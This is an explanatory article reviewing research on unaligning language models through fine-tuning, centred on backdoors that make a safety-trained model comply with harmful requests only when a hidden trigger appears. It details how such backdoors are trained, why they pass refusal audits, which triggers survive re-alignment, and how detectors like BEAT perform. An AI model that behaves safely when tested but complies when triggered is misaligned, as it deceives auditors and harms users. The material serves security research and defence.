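# Stealthy and persistent unalignment of language models through backdoors planted in fine-tuning

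## How fine-tuning can undo safety training

Unalignment means removing a language model's safety training by training it further. Ordinarily, the resulting model answers harmful requests from anyone. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) describes a concealed form, in which the model still refuses harmful requests unless they contain a pattern of words the attacker chose. The three Pennsylvania State University researchers presented the work in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It matters mostly to companies that let customers retrain a model and then host the result, and to anyone who downloads a model that a stranger has modified.

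Developers first train a large language model on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage does not teach the model to refuse requests. Safety alignment is the later training that makes it refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Developers usually train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on people's preferences between answers.

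Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples. A shop might fine-tune a model on a few hundred of its customer conversations so that it answers in the house style. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anybody with suitable hardware can do this. If the weights are secret, the developer may offer a fine-tuning API, a paid service in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the resulting model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement, in which the customer can use the new model but never gets access to its weights.

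### The same objective with different data

Ordinary fine-tuning needs a set $D$ of pairs, each made of a request $x$ and the answer $y$ that the trainer wants. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in $D$. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss raises the log-probability of the desired answers. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the product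 rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.3.

Nothing in the formula refers to safety. A developer who wants refusals fills $D$ with harmful requests and polite refusals, a developer who wants a cooking assistant fills it with recipes, and an attacker fills it with harmful requests and answers that comply. Cao and colleagues use this objective unchanged, and Qi and colleagues add only a standing instruction to each request. Unalignment therefore changes only the data. Earlier training made the model refuse by raising the probability of certain tokens in certain contexts, and later training can lower that probability again.

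### How little data it takes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that surprisingly few examples can undo safety training. They fine-tuned two safety-aligned models on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful examples, then tested them on 330 other harmful instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the share that received the worst grade. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model they could access only through the company's fine-tuning API, ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat, Meta's conversational model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% after ten examples and 80% after a hundred. Harmless data also weakened safety, though less severely. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%.

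In the same month, *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for eight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and an hour of computing on one graphics processor. The models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions before the attack, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. The test questions came from categories of harm that the training examples did not cover, so the models had not just memorised some answers. The models also lost little general ability. The larger Llama-2-chat model averaged 55.8 over six general benchmarks before the attack and 55.1 after. Yang and colleagues say that Meta used about 100,000 examples to make that model safe, a thousand times as many as the attack needed.

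Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that a hundred examples can affect requests nothing like them because the model learns to comply instead of refuse, and the topic of the examples matters less than one would think. They took harmless requests, inserted words that made a Llama 3.1 model refuse them, and trained the model to give the ordinary harmless answers. The trained model complied with 69% of harmful test requests when four such words had been scattered through each training request, but only 5% when the same four words had always been at the end. Before training, the model had refused the two sets of altered requests about equally often (91% and 94%). The researchers think a cue in a fixed place lets the model learn a narrow rule about that cue, whereas scattered cues leave it no rule to learn except to refuse less. They ran each condition only once, but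 chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The result is relevant to backdoors, which depend on a model's ability to learn a narrow rule and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

Other work suggests that safety training instils refusals only shallowly. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), it mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. If so, an attacker has to change little more than the start of an answer. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) adds that models trained away from their safe behaviour quickly return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that training a model back to an earlier stage is easier than training it forwards.

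In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a given input, after an attack with 100 harmful examples. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's activations still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in the unaligned model, with a score between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. When they copied activations from the original model into the unaligned one at a sufficiently deep layer, the refusals came back. The attack had evidently preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but broken the step from that distinction to refusal. The distinction probably comes from the original training on text and owes little to alignment, because models that had never had safety training separated the same requests almost as well.

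### Whether newer models are still vulnerable

Open-weight models released since Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are still easy to unalign, though developers have had three years to respond. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 of these newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and searched for the most damaging training settings for each. They allowed only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests. Five of them had defences against tampering. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst compliance score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Larger models were vulnerable too. With 64 harmful examples,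 the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached a compliance score of 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93.

The attack also takes about as few examples as it did in 2023. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed 13, one for each category of harm, to badly weaken the safety of Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, a Chinese model. The exception was Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which resisted the ordinary fine-tuning described above but not a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It is unclear how far that resistance extends, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on ten harmful examples collapsed refusals in a smaller Gemma 2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%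 in its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, while the model kept its abilities.

All of these newer results concern models with public weights. Zhang and colleagues left out proprietary models for legal reasons. A provider that controls the training run can inspect the data and test the resulting model. Whether these checks help depends on the attacker's goal, which is the starting point of the paper by Cao and colleagues.

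### Unalignment without a trigger, and its repair

Before developing a new attack, Cao and colleagues repeated the known one and then tried to reverse it. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat and a later release of GPT-3.5 Turbo than the one Qi and colleagues had used. In one version of the attack, they trained the models on 87 harmful requests with answers that complied, and in another they mixed in 400 ordinary conversations.

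The test used 300 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 500 harmful requests, and 50 from the test set of TDC 2023, a competition on detecting hidden behaviour in models. None of these requests appeared in the training data. GPT-4 judged whether each answer complied. The attack success rate is the share of test requests that the tested model answers with harmful content.

They then fine-tuned each unaligned model again, this time on harmful requests paired with refusals, a step called re-alignment. They used only 20 refusal examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same 20 plus 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

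| Test set | Model | Original | Trained on harmful data | Then re-aligned | Trained on mixed data | Then re-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama-2-chat 7B | 0% | 96.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| AdvBench | Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.3% | 94% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| AdvBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TDC 2023 | Llama-2-chat 7B | 2% | 84% | 0% | 84% | 6% |
| TDC 2023 | Llama-2-chat 13B | 2% | 80% | 2% | 92% | 6% |
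| TDC 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 94% | 0% | 92% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer after the process than before it on both test sets. The AdvBench figures somewhat overstate how well the repair worked, since the 20 refusal examples also came from AdvBench. TDC 2023 is a more independent test, and the repair worked nearly as well there. The remaining 6% is three requests out of 50.

The experiment exposes two problems for an attacker. First, the unaligned model complies with everyone, including whoever tests it. A provider or cautious user who runs a list of harmful requests through the model will see the problem at once and will not release it. Some licences for open models may require such a test. Second, even someone who runs no test can repair the model by training it a little more on a few refusals.

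The evidence that plain unalignment is easy to repair is narrower than the evidence that it is easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried to re-align newer models after several kinds of attack, but the repair was only partial and often slightly reduced general ability. When they attacked and repaired the same Llama 3.1 model five times, later repairs left more unsafe behaviour than earlier ones. Plain unalignment may therefore be more durable than the table suggests, at least for some models and methods, though it remains easy to detect in every case.

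### Backdoors and the three goals

Cao and colleagues used backdoors to remove both weaknesses. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, someone could fine-tune a cooking assistant that writes recipes in plain prose so that it writes them in rhyme only when a request contains the words "blue kettle". "Blue kettle" is the trigger and the rhyming is the backdoor. A cook could use the assistant for years without discovering the backdoor.

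A trigger can also be a long passage or even a topic, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks that treats triggers as a class of conditions on the input. The survey distinguishes backdoors from what it calls safety alignment drift, where a model's behaviour shifts without any trigger. The experiment in the table is an example of drift.

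If the trigger produces compliance instead of a rhyme, the model refuses harmful requests until the trigger is present. Qi and colleagues had already put a short trigger into GPT-3.5 Turbo to show that an attacker could get past a safety audit. The model's answers received the worst grade 4.2% of the time without the trigger and 63.3% of the time with it. That demonstration did not test whether the backdoor would survive a repair. Cao and colleagues required their backdoor to survive one, and set three goals for their attack.

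**Effectiveness** means that the model answers any harmful request that contains the trigger, including requests unlike those in the training data. The measure is the attack success rate on test requests with the trigger added.

**Stealth** means that a backdoored model behaves like a safe one when the trigger is absent. The researchers measured it by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests without the trigger that the model refuses. A sudden drop in the model's usefulness for ordinary work would also arouse suspicion, so they tracked its general ability on two standard benchmarks.

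**Persistence** means that the backdoor still works after someone who does not know the trigger re-aligns the model. The measure is again the attack success rate with the trigger, now after re-alignment.

The attack success rate here covers requests with the trigger, and the refusal rate covers requests without it, so a successful backdoor scores high on both. Even on the same requests, the two rates need not add up to 100%, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Lee and colleagues scored about 91,000 answers to harmful requests for both refusal and safety. The two scores disagreed on about one in ten answers, mostly ones that were harmless but not refusals.

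Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune a safety-aligned model and put anything into the training data. Anyone who has the weights of Llama-2-chat can do this. The attacker has much less control over GPT-3.5 Turbo, because they must submit the data to OpenAI, which runs the training and does not disclose its method. The researchers acknowledge that they did not consider a provider that screens uploads with an advanced tool such as a GPT-4 judge, which might catch the harmful examples before training begins.

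## Why ordinary safety tests miss a hidden trigger

An ordinary safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. A backdoored model can pass because the attacker trains it to refuse harmful requests that don't contain the trigger.

### Three kinds of training example

Cao and colleagues mixed three kinds of examples in their training data. They paired harmful requests containing the trigger with answers that comply, and harmful requests without it with refusals, so that the model would learn to comply when the trigger appears and keep refusing otherwise. They also included ordinary requests with ordinary answers to keep the model useful. For the long triggers, the mixture had 20 harmful requests, each used once with the trigger and once without, and 400 ordinary conversations, so fewer than one example in twenty contained the trigger.

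Because every harmful request appears in both versions, its topic and wording cannot tell the model whether to comply. Only the trigger can. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has just two possible answers, and that it ignores the trigger. It then gives compliance the same probability $p$ in both versions and refusal the remaining $1-p$, so its average loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] \ge \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

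Training cannot bring the loss of a model that ignores the trigger below 0.69. A model that uses the trigger and gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.95 in each version of the prompt has a loss of 0.05. Since training lowers the loss, it pushes the model towards the conditional rule. The trigger is also the same words in the same place every time, and Wang and colleagues' experiment with fixed and scattered words suggests that a fixed cue makes a narrow rule easy to learn.

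For the Llama models, the compliant answers in the training data needed only an opening phrase that agreed to help, with no harmful content. When tested, the trained models completed the answers themselves. This fits the view that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo copied such examples too closely, agreeing to help and then stopping, so the researchers trained it on full answers.

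### What a refusal test measures

To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker needs the model to have a high probability of refusing a harmful request $x$. The attacker also needs a high probability of compliance with $x \oplus t$, the same request with the trigger inserted. A refusal test estimates only the first probability, so a backdoored model can pass it.

The backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat model shows how little a model's refusal of plain harmful requests reveals about its behavior when a trigger is present. The trigger was a passage of about 30 words, placed partly before the request and partly after it. The model refused all 300 plain AdvBench requests but answered 289 of them (96.3%) when the trigger was added. An auditor who saw only the refusals could correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model answers fewer than about 1% of such requests without the trigger.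 Testing 3,000 plain requests would make that estimate more precise but would still not show how the model responds to requests with the trigger.

The table gives the results for this type of trigger before any attempt at repair.

| Test set | Model | Refusal rate, original | Refusal rate, backdoored | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama-2-chat 7B | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
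| AdvBench | Llama-2-chat 13B | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |
| AdvBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.3% | 100% | 96% |
| TDC 2023 | Llama-2-chat 7B | 98% | 82% | 88% |
| TDC 2023 | Llama-2-chat 13B | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| TDC 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 100% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safer after the attack than before it, presumably because the attack included training on refusals. Its original refusal rate, given as 85.3%, may be a misprint for 95.3%, but the rate rose after the attack in either case. Cao and colleagues report elsewhere that the original model answered 4.7% of these requests, and the refusal and answer rates add up to 100% for all the other original models.

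### Signs a careful auditor could notice

The backdoors in the Llama models were less well hidden. On TDC 2023, the 7B model's refusals fell from 49 of 50 requests to 41. The GPT-4 judge that scored both refusals and attack success was told to check only for substantive harmful content, so it counted evasive answers and empty promises as refusals. The nine failures were therefore harmful answers to requests without a trigger. An auditor who compared this model with the original would have good reason to investigate. The problem probably didn't show up on AdvBench because the refusal examples in the training data also came from AdvBench. Backdoors with short triggers also produced harmful answers when the trigger was absent, and with one of them the 13B model's refusal rate on TDC 2023 fell to 68%.

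The backdoored models also lost some general ability. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, the 7B Llama model fell from 6.27 to 5.68 and the 13B model from 6.65 to 6.05, about 9% each. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.43 to 7.98, or about 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each Llama model lost about two percentage points.

These losses are weak evidence of a backdoor, because much of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning itself. After one pass through the training data, the trigger worked on only 21.7% of requests, but the 7B model's MT-Bench score had already dropped to 5.98. A provider would probably see drops of this size in harmless customer models too.

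In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on five newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Three of them complied with none of 50 harmful requests when the trigger was absent, but with 56% to 82% when it was present. The other two, both base Llama models without safety training, complied with 10% and 78% when the trigger was absent. The test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so it may overstate how much harm these two models would do. Still, a model that seldom refuses before the attack has little safe behaviour for the attack to preserve, and 20 refusals in the training data may not be enough to create it.

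### Finding the trigger by chance

Cao and colleagues tested how much of the trigger the 7B Llama model needed by dropping words from it at random, with a new selection for each request. The attack success rate was 96.3% with the whole trigger, 86.7% with a quarter of the words missing, 63.3% with half missing and 8.3% with three quarters missing. They then cut the trigger into six fragments of three to eight words and tried each one alone. The best two fragments worked on 6.7% of requests and the worst two on none.

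The trigger thus works without an exact match, unlike a password, but a tester would need to include roughly half of its words to see the backdoor clearly. A single fragment would have a weaker effect, though a tester would still notice it. A success rate of 6.7% means that the model gives harmful answers to 20 of 300 requests that it otherwise always refuses.

The hard part is guessing the fragment. Four words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 match a particular four-word fragment on average once in $10^{16}$ attempts. Real sentences are more predictable than random words, and a trigger from a well-known text would be easier to guess than one the attacker composed. The experiments also do not show whether a different passage in a similar style would activate the backdoor. If it did, testers could shorten the search considerably by trying one passage in each of many styles.

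### Checking inputs while the model is in use

An attacker has to send the trigger at some point, so a defender can also watch what users send. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called BEAT, which needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities. The trigger weakens the model's refusal of any harmful request in the same prompt, including one the defender adds, and BEAT exploits this side effect.

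1. The defender chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. Yi and colleagues took the one with the most consistent answers from ten candidates.
2. The defender sends the probe alone, samples ten answers and stores the first ten words of each.
3. When a user's input arrives, the defender attaches it to the end of the probe, samples ten answers to the combination and again keeps the first ten words.
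4. A small separate model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the defender measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the defender blocks the input.

With ten answers in each set, the distance is

$$D = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} d\left(v_i,\, v'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

where $v_i$ are the vectors for the probe alone, $v'_i$ are the vectors for the probe with the user's input, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way. Each $\pi$ is a way of pairing the answers in one set with those in the other, so $D$ is the average distance under the best pairing.

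For example, suppose a user asks for a soup recipe. The model still refuses the probe, and any two refusals are about 0.05 apart, so $D$ is about 0.05. If the input contains the trigger and eight of the ten answers comply, each at a distance of 0.9 from any refusal, $D$ rises to 0.73. A harmful request without the trigger hardly changes $D$, because the model refuses that request too.

Yi and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untriggered one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. They trained long-trigger backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the same passage as Cao and colleagues. BEAT reached an AUROC of between 99.7% and 100%, and it caught every triggered input when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. A check took about a second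 on the Llama model. At that false-alarm rate, however, a service with a million harmless requests a day would block 50,000 of them.

BEAT's accuracy also depends on where the refusal appears in an answer. When Yi and colleagues trained a backdoor whose harmful answers opened with a refusal, the detector's AUROC fell to 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing. It recovered to 96.1% when BEAT used 50 tokens of each answer, which required more computation.

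### Why later tests caught so little

Two re-tests of BEAT in 2026 had much worse results. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the long-trigger backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 97.1% of triggered requests and 1.4% of plain ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught 32% of triggered inputs on AdvBench and 3% on MaliciousInstruct, another list of harmful requests. On Qwen3.5 9B it caught 15% and 0%. On Gemma 4 12B it caught 65% and 0%, but those figures are hard to interpret because the trigger worked on only 22% of requests. Li and colleagues ran BEAT on their five small models and caught at most 2% of triggered inputs, with AUROC between 4% and 74%.

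Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B, so model size cannot explain the gap between 32% and 100%, but their training data differed. A third of the examples in the original BEAT experiment contained the trigger, compared with fewer than a twentieth in the recipe that Zhang and colleagues followed. Heavier training on the trigger might make the backdoor affect the whole prompt more strongly. But when Yi and colleagues used 10 triggered examples instead of 50, AUROC stayed above 99%, though they tested this only with a one-word trigger.

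The trigger's position is another possible cause. In the original attack, one part of the trigger comes before the request and another part after it. BEAT puts its probe at the start of the prompt, ahead of the trigger's first part, and a backdoor that has learned the trigger's position may respond less. Yi and colleagues saw a mild effect of this sort, a drop in AUROC to 93.7%, with a trigger based on sentence structure, which the added probe can disturb.

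The choice of harmful requests clearly affects detection. On two older backdoored models with other triggers, Zhang and colleagues caught 100% and 98% of triggered inputs with AdvBench, but 5% and 0% with MaliciousInstruct. The high figures suggest they set up the detector properly. The low figures may partly reflect the threshold, because a few untriggered inputs with unusually high scores can push it above the scores of nearly all triggered inputs. Li and colleagues tested BEAT on a different type of backdoor, where it caught only 1% of triggered inputs at the same false-alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 92.6%.

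Li and colleagues attribute the detector's poor results on the small models to missing safety training. If a base model does not reliably refuse the probe, the trigger has no refusal to weaken. In all three base models, ordinary inputs changed the answers to the probe more than triggered inputs did. The AUROC of 4% therefore means the detector ranked the inputs almost perfectly, but in reverse. The instruction-trained Qwen model was not a fair test either, because the trigger worked on only 4% and 8% of requests in two related runs.

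The result for the remaining model, the instruction-trained Llama with 3 billion parameters, is harder to explain away. The test used only 50 clean inputs, so two or three high scores among them determined the threshold. But this model refused every plain request, its trigger worked on at least 80% of requests in each run, and BEAT caught one of 50 triggered inputs.

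## How well the backdoor survives further safety training

Someone who distrusts a model can re-align it as a precaution, without first finding a backdoor. They don't know the trigger, so none of the harmful requests they train on contain it. A backdoor is persistent if its trigger still works after this training. Cao and colleagues tested persistence using the re-alignment method that had almost completely reversed unalignment that didn't use a trigger.

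The researchers re-aligned each model at three levels, which differed only in the number of passes through the re-alignment data: one, two or three for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three, five or seven for the Llama models. The Llama data included ordinary conversations as well as refusals because training on refusals alone removed a short-trigger backdoor from the 7B model less thoroughly than training on both.

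### Short and long triggers

In the table below, the short trigger is a few unrelated words, and the long one is the passage of about 30 words described earlier. The figures are attack success rates on AdvBench with the trigger present. Vicuna 7B is a chat model that another group fine-tuned from Llama 2.

| Trigger | Model | Before re-alignment | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
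| Short | Llama-2-chat 7B | 94.7% | 42% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Short | Llama-2-chat 13B | 97.3% | 24% | 7% | 2.7% |
| Short | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 91.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Short | Vicuna 7B | 96.7% | 60% | 41.7% | 40% |
| Long | Llama-2-chat 7B | 96.3% | 91% | 92% | 25.3% |
| Long | Llama-2-chat 13B | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| Long | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 72% |
| Long | Vicuna 7B | 96.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 81.7% |

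After Level 2, the long trigger still worked on more than 80% of requests in all four models, while the short trigger had almost no effect in three of them. In the fourth, Vicuna, the short trigger still worked on 40% of requests after the strongest repair.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to tell whether the backdoor is gone and re-alignment can stop. The long-trigger versions of the two Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused at least 99% of AdvBench requests without the trigger, both before re-alignment and at every level after it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's short-trigger backdoor survived one pass of re-alignment almost intact and nearly vanished after the second, but the model refused every request without the trigger throughout.

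In the 7B Llama model, the long trigger's success rate on AdvBench fell from 92% to 25.3% at level 3, but the trigger still worked on 60% of TDC 2023 requests. On TDC 2023 it also worked on 80% of requests in the 13B model and 74% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The refusals used for re-alignment came from AdvBench, so the extra passes may have taught the models more about refusing requests like AdvBench's than about refusing harmful requests in general.

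### The explanation from activations

Cao and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of trigger does to the model's activations. Their argument has three steps:

1. Re-alignment trains the model on plain harmful requests. It therefore mostly changes how the model responds when its activations resemble those of a plain harmful request.
2. A short trigger barely alters the activations, so the change also reaches requests that contain the trigger, and the model starts refusing them.
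3. A long trigger moves the activations far from those of the plain request, so re-alignment leaves the response to triggered requests mostly as it was.

To check how far a trigger moves the activations, they used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The researchers compared the activations at the last input token for a request containing the trigger with those for the same request without it, and then with those for the trigger alone.

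At layer 25 of 32 in the 7B Llama model, a request with a short phrase added had a similarity of 0.93 to the plain request and 0.44 to the phrase. With the long sentence added, the similarity was 0.43 to the plain request and 0.79 to the sentence. The next table lists the layer 25 similarities and the AdvBench attack success rates for all six triggers the researchers measured this way.

| Model and trigger | Similarity to plain request | Success after level 2 | Success after level 3 |
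|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B, short phrase | 0.93 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, short unrelated words | 0.82 | 2% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna 7B, short unrelated words | 0.71 | 41.7% | 40% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, long list of random words | 0.53 | 76% | 51.3% |
| Vicuna 7B, long sentence | 0.52 | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, long sentence | 0.43 | 92% | 25.3% |

After level 2, the lower the similarity, the more of the backdoor survives, as the explanation predicts. Vicuna's short trigger moved the activations further than Llama's short triggers did, and it also survived better, although it was no longer than they were. This is some evidence that similarity matters independently of trigger length. The pattern breaks down at level 3, where the trigger with the lowest similarity lost most of its effect.

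This is a correlation across six cases in two models. The experiments measured how far each trigger moves the activations, but nobody directly tested whether the backdoor survives re-alignment because triggered inputs have different activations. A direct test would keep the trigger fixed, train one model to keep its activations for triggered inputs close to those for inputs without the trigger, and check whether the backdoor became easier to remove.

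Another plausible explanation is that a long trigger contains many cues. The earlier word-dropping experiment showed that the model needs only some of them, so re-alignment might have to weaken most of the cues before the backdoor fails. If so, the change in activations would be a side effect of the trigger's length and would not itself protect the backdoor.

### Length was not the only difference

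In the main comparison, the short and long triggers differed in position and training data as well as length. The short triggers came at the end of the request, whereas the long ones came partly before and partly after it. The training data for the short triggers also contained more ordinary conversations, with 1,000 for the 7B Llama model and 600 for the other models, compared with 400 for the long triggers.

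Cao and colleagues partly separated the effects of trigger length and placement in a further experiment on the 7B Llama model. They built triggers in five styles and three lengths, placed them before the request, after it or on both sides, and re-aligned each model at level 1. Placement mattered about as much as length. Triggers of 20 to 30 tokens split across both sides still worked on 78.3% of AdvBench requests on average, slightly more than the 76% for triggers of 60 to 70 tokens placed only at the end.

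Lengthening a trigger may do little until it is quite long. After level 1, triggers of 20 to 30 tokens placed at the end averaged 40%, while the much shorter end trigger in the main experiment kept 42%. This comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over five styles and the second comes from a single trigger. Within each placement, though, longer triggers did survive better. The experiment did not include a trigger of a few words split across both sides, which would best show how much of the original advantage came from placement.

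It also did not test the effect of the ordinary conversations. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the amount of clean data hardly affects whether a backdoor takes hold. In Llama 3.1 8B, success depended mainly on the number of triggered examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. But they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training, so the amount of clean data may still affect how long a backdoor lasts.

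Souly and colleagues found that the way an attacker mixes clean and triggered data can affect how long a backdoor lasts. In another experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, using three mixtures of the two kinds of data. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first. Further training on clean text slowly weakened them, but at different rates. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about which mixtures make backdoors last longest.

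### What re-alignment costs

Stronger re-alignment might eventually remove a long-trigger backdoor, but Cao and colleagues argue that the model would lose too much ability. They report that MT-Bench scores after level 3 were 15% lower for the 7B Llama model, 25% lower for the 13B model and 9% lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Those losses are relative to the original models, so they include the damage that the attacker's fine-tuning had already done. Relative to the backdoored models, which are what a defender starts with, the score after level 3 was lower by about 6% for the 7B model (5.68 to 5.36), 18% for the 13B model (6.05 to 4.98) and 4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.98 to 7.69). On the MMLU knowledge test, each Llama model lost just under three percentage points.

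The drop in MT-Bench score is therefore a strong objection to further safety training only for the 13B model, which lost almost a fifth of its score while the trigger still worked on 72% of AdvBench requests. For the 7B model, moving from level 2 to level 3 lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.18 points and cut attack success on AdvBench from 92% to 25.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose slightly between those levels, from 7.64 to 7.69, so a defender could have kept training it.

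All three levels also reused the same 20 refusals. A defender with more computing time would probably collect more varied refusals rather than train on the same 20 a seventh time. The original experiments don't show how well the backdoor would survive training on several hundred refusals. The researchers call for re-alignment methods that better balance safety and usefulness.

### Re-tests on newer models

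The two teams that re-tested the BEAT detector in 2026 also re-tested persistence. Li and colleagues published their results in May, and Zhang and colleagues published theirs in November. Both teams used long triggers.

| Team | Model | Success before re-alignment | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, base | 84% | 86% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, base | 96% | 100% |
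| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 82% | 88% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, base | 64% | 72% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 56% | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B | 22% | 1.4% |

The backdoor can persist in newer models, but not reliably, and the model family does not predict whether it will. In May the backdoor survived in the instruction-trained Llama and almost vanished from the instruction-trained Qwen, and in November the reverse happened.

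The May figures are less reliable than the other set because they come from only 50 requests and were scored by searching for standard refusal phrases. Li and colleagues describe some of the rises as re-alignment making the backdoor stronger, but the rise from 82% to 88% is only three requests and could easily be chance. In the 3B base model, re-alignment also raised apparent compliance without the trigger from 10% to 100%, which training on refusals should not do. The model may have broken down and started producing text that was neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, which this scoring would count as a success.

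The fall from 56% to 6% is too large to be chance, but the starting figure is doubtful. In the same paper's other experiments, nominally the same attack on the same Qwen model started at 21%, 8% and 4%. If the backdoor often failed to take hold in this model, its disappearance is weak evidence that re-alignment works. Li and colleagues also describe their test trigger as a prefix, and in the original experiments triggers placed before the request were the least persistent. They conclude that the original claim needs qualifying, which seems right, but they mistakenly say it was based on a single model. Cao and colleagues had tested two sizes of Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna.

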